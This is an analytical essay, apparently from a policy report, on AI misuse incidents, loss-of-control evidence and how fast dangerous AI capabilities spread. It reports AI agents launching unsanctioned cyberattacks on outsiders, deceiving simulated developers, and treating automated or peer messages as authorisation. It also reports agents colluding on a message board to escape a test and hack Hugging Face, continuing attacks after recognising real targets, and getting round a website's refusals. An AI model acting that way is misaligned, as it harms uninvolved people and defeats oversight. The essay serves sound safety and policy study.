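In several incidents, models had attacked real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI wanted to know whether it would do something similar. AISI used other language models to simulate the whole scenario, including the internet, so that no attack could reach a real person. It also switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such behaviour, to see what the model would attempt without them. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, September 2026) describes the results.

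GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and used them to deceive simulated software developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

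GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is arguably progress because it gives people a chance to refuse. But a company that runs thousands of agents will probably automate many of its replies, and a vague reply would be a poor safeguard.

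OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably behaves as intended. AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a model can improve across hundreds of ordinary situations and get worse in one. The 29.2% figure counts only completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. An older model that tried and failed would score the same as one that never tried. However, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, so greater skill at finishing attacks is probably not the whole explanation.

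AISI chose a situation where earlier models had misbehaved, gave GPT-6 Astra a hacking task and removed a safeguard. The rate of cyberattacks in this test, three runs out of ten, therefore doesn't describe how the model behaves for ordinary customers, such as someone using it to edit a report.

Testing models with their safeguards switched off makes sense for studying both misuse and loss of control. For misuse, it shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do with a similar open-weight model. For loss of control, it shows what might happen if a developer ran the model internally without its public filters, or if the filters failed.

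### Skills for self-replication

An unsanctioned attack is much less dangerous if engineers can turn the model off. To escape their control for long, the model would have to run copies of itself on machines they don't control. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) at AISI tested the necessary skills separately in *RepliBench*, using 20 kinds of task that covered obtaining money, computing power and model weights, setting up copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running.

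Black and colleagues tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only nine in their hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights when security was simple, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

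That conclusion is now old, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out more than a year before Mythos Preview and models have since become much better at breaking into networks. Still, a model that can do each part separately may be unable to do them all in order, just as the beginners in the laboratory could often complete one task but rarely all three. It would also have to pay for a large amount of computing power without attracting attention. And a test of skills doesn't show whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to.

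### When a model recognises the test

AI models can recognise tests at least some of the time, and may then behave unusually well, as a person might when an inspector is watching. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group scored 92%.

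If a model behaves perfectly in something it has recognised as a test, the developer learns little about how it would behave elsewhere. The developer also learns little about what a model can do if it deliberately does badly on a capability test, though nothing in AISI's account of the cyber ranges suggests that this happened.

Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading if the model recognises the test, because it may see no harm in attacking targets it believes are imaginary. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September test. After reviewing the transcripts and the earlier incidents, it still thought it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

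More realistic tests would help, but they can put real people at risk, because the surest way to make a model believe it is attacking real people is to connect it to them. In July, models in one of AISI's own evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into someone else's software, though it caused no real-world harm.

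### Turning results into risks

Uplift tests measure how much AI helps people perform a task. A comparison group lets researchers separate the effect of AI from that of the internet, practice or luck. But the result depends on who the participants are and how long they have. If undergraduates show an uplift of 1.4 in an eight-week trial, the uplift for a trained chemist working for two years could be much higher or lower.

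A small uplift can also compound over a long project. Suppose that an attack requires ten steps, that an unaided group has a 50% chance of completing each one, and that AI raises this to 60%. The chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Each step is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed, but the whole attack is about six times as likely to. If AI helped with only five of the steps, the attack would be about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

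GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* handles this problem by dividing an attack into stages and estimating six quantities from past cases, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. This makes disagreements easier to find, because two people can see whether they differ about laboratory skill or about how many terrorists want a pathogen. But a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues can supply only some of these numbers, and it can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

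Tests of a model's behaviour cover only situations that somebody has thought of, and they can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A developer that then used the model a million times in similar situations should expect about 1,000 dangerous runs. Most of them might do no harm, because monitoring caught them or the model failed, but the developer could not have predicted their number from the clean test result.

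For loss of control to cause a catastrophe, a model would need to have a dangerous tendency, get past the developer's monitoring, and keep going after people tried to stop it. Researchers have some evidence on each of these conditions, but it comes mostly from separate tests of different models, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often the conditions would occur together. Forecasters have the same difficulty with engineered pandemics, though they can study past biological attacks and accidents. AISI could design its September test because models had already misbehaved in the way it tested for. AISI calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

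## Recorded attacks with AI and unauthorized actions by AI agents

Real incidents are the best evidence of who will try to do harm, because tests can show only what people and AI models are able to do. The record of incidents is short, and much of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have reasons to present themselves well. We can ask the same questions about a hacker who uses AI and an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative: who acted, how they got access, what harm followed, and whether keeping AI from rogue actors would have prevented it.

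### A Chinese espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

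People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, exploited them, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

Claude also made things up, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into at least some of these targets without AI, so Claude may mainly have made the attacks faster and less laborious.

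Anthropic's account is hard to check, though the broad story is more credible than the exact percentage. The account names no victims, doesn't explain why Anthropic attributes the attack to the Chinese state, and contains no technical traces that other companies could look for on their own networks. Some security researchers complained about this when the account was published. Anthropic also gives only a general description of how it calculated the 80–90% figure, which might be a share of actions, hours or something else. It has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude to defenders and urges them to use more AI. But it also admitted, against that interest, that its safeguards failed to stop the hackers at first and that Claude gave them false information.

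China is a rival great power, not a rogue actor in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. The hackers used Claude on Anthropic's servers, so they didn't need their own chips or a copy of the weights. Of the three levers Hendrycks and colleagues propose, only AI security, which includes filters and customer checks, could have stopped them. The hackers lied about who they were, and Anthropic was late to detect the campaign and close their accounts. It could not have done that if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers. Losing an account also does little to stop a government that has its own AI industry.

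### Criminals, other governments and terrorists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes three earlier cases. One criminal operation used Claude Code for large-scale extortion. Another criminal, who had only basic coding skills, sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) he had made with AI. This is a clear example of uplift, since he probably couldn't have written it himself. The third case was a North Korean scheme to fraudulently get jobs at foreign companies. North Korea is a small pariah state, so it counts as a rogue actor, but the scheme was a way to make money, not a step towards mass killing.

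Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group used AI at every stage, and its AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware when security products detected it.

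Outsiders can check more of this account than of the one about GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical traces of the attacks, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. Anthropic also says its attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

The same report describes criminals who appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached systems at an airline that held the records of tens of millions of passengers. They also stole the digital keys that let their victims' software use AI services, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities wouldn't have helped much against those attacks, because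 the key belonged to a legitimate customer's account.

Anthropic concludes that the skill shown in an attack is no longer a good clue to who is behind it. CyberScoop highlights another of Anthropic's examples, a group of Chinese undergraduates who in effect mass-produced ways of breaking into software. Anthropic can see how such people use Claude, but it can judge less well what they could have done without it.

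Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and in that case somebody was illicitly copying a model by distillation. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or the attackers may not have needed more capable models than the ones they had. Either way, a rule that covered only the most advanced systems would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

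There are some signs of interest in deadlier weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes cases involving people in China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, with misuse that included work on weapons software and biological research. Anthropic says it shut these efforts down, so they are poor evidence of how far the people involved would have got.

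The evidence on terrorists' use of AI is more limited. Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram are valuable because they don't depend on AI companies detecting misuse. In the United States, police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained only information already available on the internet. Federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chatbot. Both attackers died, and several other people were injured. Neither case shows that the attacker would have failed using a search engine instead.

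None of these was a mass-casualty attack, and Juelich knew of none that had resulted from Boko Haram's use of AI. The Belfer Center called its study of the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack a "pre-mortem" because the attack hadn't happened yet.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents attacking outsiders without instructions took place in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some of them found a way to communicate with each other, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

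Researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

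The agents were trying to pass the test. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes that the test's designers hadn't noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents involved had already worked out the right flag by cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

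OpenAI's training probably contributed. During one training run for the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

One agent read the message board, called what it found "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another recognized that it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after treating a different agent's message telling it to go as authorization. Company policy would not have let an employee accept such an order from a stranger.

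The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of the company's code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's investigation found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That probably limited the damage, but the agents had enough access to do far more.

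OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. By then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

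OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has improved the system since learning of the break-in. OpenAI also found that the model was less than a hundredth as likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

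Keeping AI away from terrorists would not have prevented any of this. Nobody had stolen or published the model, and the people in charge of it were testing it to make it safer.

### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but a developer that runs so many tests can expect even rare failures.

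In the tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude therefore had some reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. The model had considered early on that the attack might be real, but persuaded itself that it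 was still in a simulation. The third model, a research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model chose to stop, but cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That view is reasonable for the start of each attack, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had been given a false account of its situation but continued after noticing that something was wrong.

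In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent, which was not undergoing a hacking test, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

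The harm was small. The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, pointed out that the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals.

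OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by writing to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, adds that the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after that. The government's own systems had not detected it. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

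The Medicare case was not the only one that OpenAI disclosed in September. ITPro mentions six others in which its agents misbehaved.

In a later incident, in October, a research firm outside the leading AI companies, Trajectory Labs, told a group of agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant maths test, and looked for administrators' passwords, although nobody had told them to attack a website. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand account in Russian.

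### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted | How they had access | Known harm | Would denying rogue actors access have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Hackers linked to the Chinese state | Accounts on Anthropic's service | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | No. China is a rival great power |
| Espionage in Ukraine and elsewhere, 2025–26 | Hackers linked to the Russian state | Claude, mostly through automated workflows | Stolen emails, drone technology and identity records | No. Russia is a rival great power |
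| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Criminals | Claude, partly through stolen keys | Large thefts of data, followed by extortion | Only if the rule also covered criminals and stolen accounts |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | A criminal with basic coding skills | Claude | Ransomware on sale to other criminals | Perhaps, if the rule covered criminals and he had no other model |
| Job fraud, 2025 | North Korea | Claude | Fraud against employers | It would have made the fraud harder |
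| Boko Haram | A terrorist group | Major commercial AI systems | Members said AI helped make bombs more lethal | Perhaps, if similar help wasn't available elsewhere |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents | OpenAI was testing them | Stolen credentials and private code | No |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Three Claude models | Anthropic was testing them | Stolen credentials and access to company data | No |
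| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent | OpenAI was using it in an internal test | Access to internal files, but no known access to patient records | No |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 40 agents, reportedly running a Google model | An outside research firm was testing them | Repeated probing of a live website | No. The firm was a legitimate user |

States and criminals appear more often than terrorists in the misuse cases. This is a problem for a policy designed around rogue actors, a term that covers neither great powers nor ordinary criminals. Most criminals want to make money and stay out of prison, quite unlike the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The record supports the claim that AI helps attackers, but it provides much less evidence about whether AI will help someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

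Most of the agent incidents began inside the companies that a nonproliferation regime would trust. The Epoch AI case is an exception, and similar incidents may follow as more people get access to capable agents. A well-meaning customer could cause one by giving an agent an impossible task and badly written instructions. Limiting access would then reduce accidents as well as attacks.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack with AI's help were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of getting through three years without one. The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophic loss of control. A short record can rule out only very frequent disasters, and both sides of this debate are worried about rare ones.

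### What the records leave out

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. The most skilful attackers are the least likely to be detected. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. If a terrorist group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company will be able to report it. These records are therefore least likely to include the misuse that most worries advocates of nonproliferation.

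Anthropic selects its published cases of misuse because they are unusual, and says they aren't typical. They show what some attackers can do with AI, but not what share of attackers use it or whether cybercrime would have been much lower without it.

Agent incidents have the advantage that developers usually log what their agents did, but somebody has to read the logs. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The number of known incidents rose in the summer of 2026 partly because agents had become more capable and partly because companies had started searching, and it's hard to separate the two effects.

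Companies also choose what to disclose. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested these claims and that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Without a common definition of an incident, nobody can sensibly compare these totals with each other, let alone with 832 banned accounts to decide whether misuse or loss of control is more common.

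Independent investigators can help, but they depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It had to rely heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read the material. METR also acknowledges considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

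### Security failure or loss of control?

Some people read these incidents as ordinary failures of computer security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the warnings that OpenAI missed and the gaps in its monitoring. On this view, the remedies are familiar. Companies should isolate their test systems properly, monitor them, and give someone the authority to stop a test. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same approach to controlling AI.

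This is largely right about prevention. Better isolation would probably have stopped Anthropic's three incidents, and better monitoring might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But poor security alone doesn't usually cause a computer to attack another company. In the Hugging Face case, the agents found new flaws in OpenAI's defences and used them against outsiders, which nobody had asked them to do. The Medicare agent had a research task, so a misconfigured hacking test can't explain its behaviour either. OpenAI blames both weak safeguards and its models' behaviour.

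None of the incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense, because the developers could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. But they were slow to find out. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came eleven days later. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Detection may be improving. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI noticed within minutes when another agent escaped from its test environment on 20 September, but nobody stopped the run for another two hours.

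## How fast dangerous capabilities spread

Anthropic could close the accounts of the hackers it caught, but closing an account achieves much less if the hacker can download a similar model or afford to train one. Toner objects to nonproliferation because she expects every dangerous capability to become this widely available eventually.

Toner accepts most of the misuse argument, including the premise that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. She rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. The best model in the world costs more to build every year, but the cost of matching any earlier model keeps falling.

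*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives examples of the rising cost of training the most advanced models and the falling cost of reproducing a given capability. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly took up to $100 million in 2023. But by 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price. Training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

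More efficient training lets more people reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets everyone do more with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead and usually discover dangerous abilities first, but people with smaller budgets get the same abilities later.

Keeping AI from terrorists means restricting a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better model comes out. The restriction might at first apply to three or four companies, but it would later have to cover their smaller rivals, then universities, and eventually hobbyists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.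 A rule covering only the most advanced systems could exempt nearly all of those models, since GPT-3 is now far behind the frontier.

### The cost of catching up

Suppose a capability costs C to create, and the cost of reproducing it falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C ÷ r^t. The time it takes to fall to some lower cost c is therefore

t = log(C ÷ c) ÷ log(r)

If a capability costs $100 million to create, only a large company or a government can afford it. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold to be within reach of a terrorist group with $100,000 to spend. That would take about 6.3 years if the cost fell threefold a year, 3.9 years if it fell sixfold and 1.7 years if it fell sixtyfold. Researchers have estimated all three rates from studies of real models.

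The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of slightly less than threefold a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. They studied only pre-training, the first stage of training, so their estimate excludes improvements in how developers refine a model after that stage.

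Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the fall in the compute needed for a given capability at about sixfold. They combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale. To measure how much a model improves with extra compute alone, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share their training methods and data. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Their estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, depending heavily on which generation of Llama they used.

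The sixtyfold rate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the paper tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach that score between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell about sixtyfold a year by a weighted average of the results, and sixteenfold by the median.

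Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates like these and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

All these rates are for compute, not money. The compute a dollar buys has also been doubling about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues, and the last column of the table accounts for this.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Years from $100 million to $100,000 | Years if chips also get cheaper |
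|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The MIRI rates are higher partly because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability level with less compute once someone has reached it. A company catching up knows the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train its model on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) because they were studying the efficiency of training itself. For misuse, it makes more sense to include them, since a model trained with little compute is equally dangerous whether its skill comes from better methods or from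 another model's answers.

The sixtyfold figure is fragile, however. The fitted rate was about 30,000-fold a year for one score and about twofold for another. Readers of the full MIRI analysis objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, and that newer models do more processing when they answer a question, which moves some of the cost from training to use. When the analysis was rerun without two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at sixteenfold. The analysis's overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Over that range, the $100 million capability would take from 1.3 to ten years to reach $100,000, even if chips got no cheaper.

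The rate may not be constant either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Reproducing a capability more cheaply involves smaller runs, so the fall in cost might slow over time. The same study found that the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Another change that large could make costs drop suddenly. But Epoch AI cautions that the study's conclusions about large models are based on experiments on very small ones.

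### Published models

An attacker doesn't have to pay for training if somebody publishes the weights of a capable enough model. How long the attacker has to wait then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. An older Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months, so these figures show no sign that the overall gap is closing.

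Open models may lag by more than four months. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

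AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had put the lag at six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open-weight models are also much cheaper to run.

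A newer and slightly more reassuring measurement came in October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a version of the index that covers only cyber skills. This gives some reason to doubt that the gap is shrinking steadily, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

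These lags show how long ago closed models had the skills that open-weight models have now, not how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI considers one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, but GLM-5.2 matched only models from before that jump. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. If open-weight models take a year to match Mythos Preview, defenders will have had more time than the average lag suggests.

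For now, publication spreads dangerous capabilities faster than falling training costs do. At the rates in the table, a group with $100,000 would wait about one and a half to five years before it could train its own copy of a $100 million model. If somebody publishes an equivalent, the wait is probably less than a year. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement not to publish dangerous weights, which could therefore delay the spread considerably, but only if every developer capable of building such a model kept to it. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 all come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on publication would not have covered any of them. As training gets cheaper, more developers would have to agree.

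### Smuggled chips and distillation

Smuggling weakens the controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

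The effect of a leak this large depends on the purpose of the controls. Leaky controls can still slow down a company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, because it would have trouble getting them all from smugglers without anyone noticing. But 140,000 chips would be enough for 17,500 groups that each needed eight. Even if customs officers had stopped 99% of the chips, the remaining 1,400 would have been enough for 175 such groups.

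Distillation is another way around chip controls because it reduces the computing power a developer needs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and a modern model's more difficult skills may not transfer as well.

Guarding a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a copier can train on the model's answers instead. A company can limit how many questions each customer asks, but it can't stop selling answers without giving up its business. Several American companies have accused foreign rivals of distilling their models on a large scale. If a developer filters out answers about pathogens, copiers can't train on them, so the safeguards on a closed model may also make its imitators less dangerous.

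Distillation also makes followers depend on leaders, because a company that trains its models mainly on a stronger model's answers will have less to learn if nobody builds a stronger one. Slowing frontier development would therefore probably slow the spread of new capabilities, but it would not affect models already published.

### Preparing for the spread

Toner thinks governments should use the adaptation buffer to build defences. They can lengthen it by delaying a dangerous capability's spread, and she supports the current practice of leading companies keeping new models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. They can also start preparing sooner by forecasting the capability. Suppose tests give a year's warning of a new hacking skill, and open-weight models acquire it six months after the first closed model does. Defenders who act on the warning have 18 months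 to prepare, instead of the six they would have if they waited for the skill to appear.

Toner thought researchers could already foresee AI helping novices create known pathogens, so governments should start preparing. She suggested stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, expanding the systems that detect outbreaks, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. For computer security, she proposed teaching infrastructure operators what to expect, helping them change their practices, and encouraging companies to build the best available AI into widely used security software before attackers get anything similar. She isn't an expert in either field and offered these measures only as a sketch.

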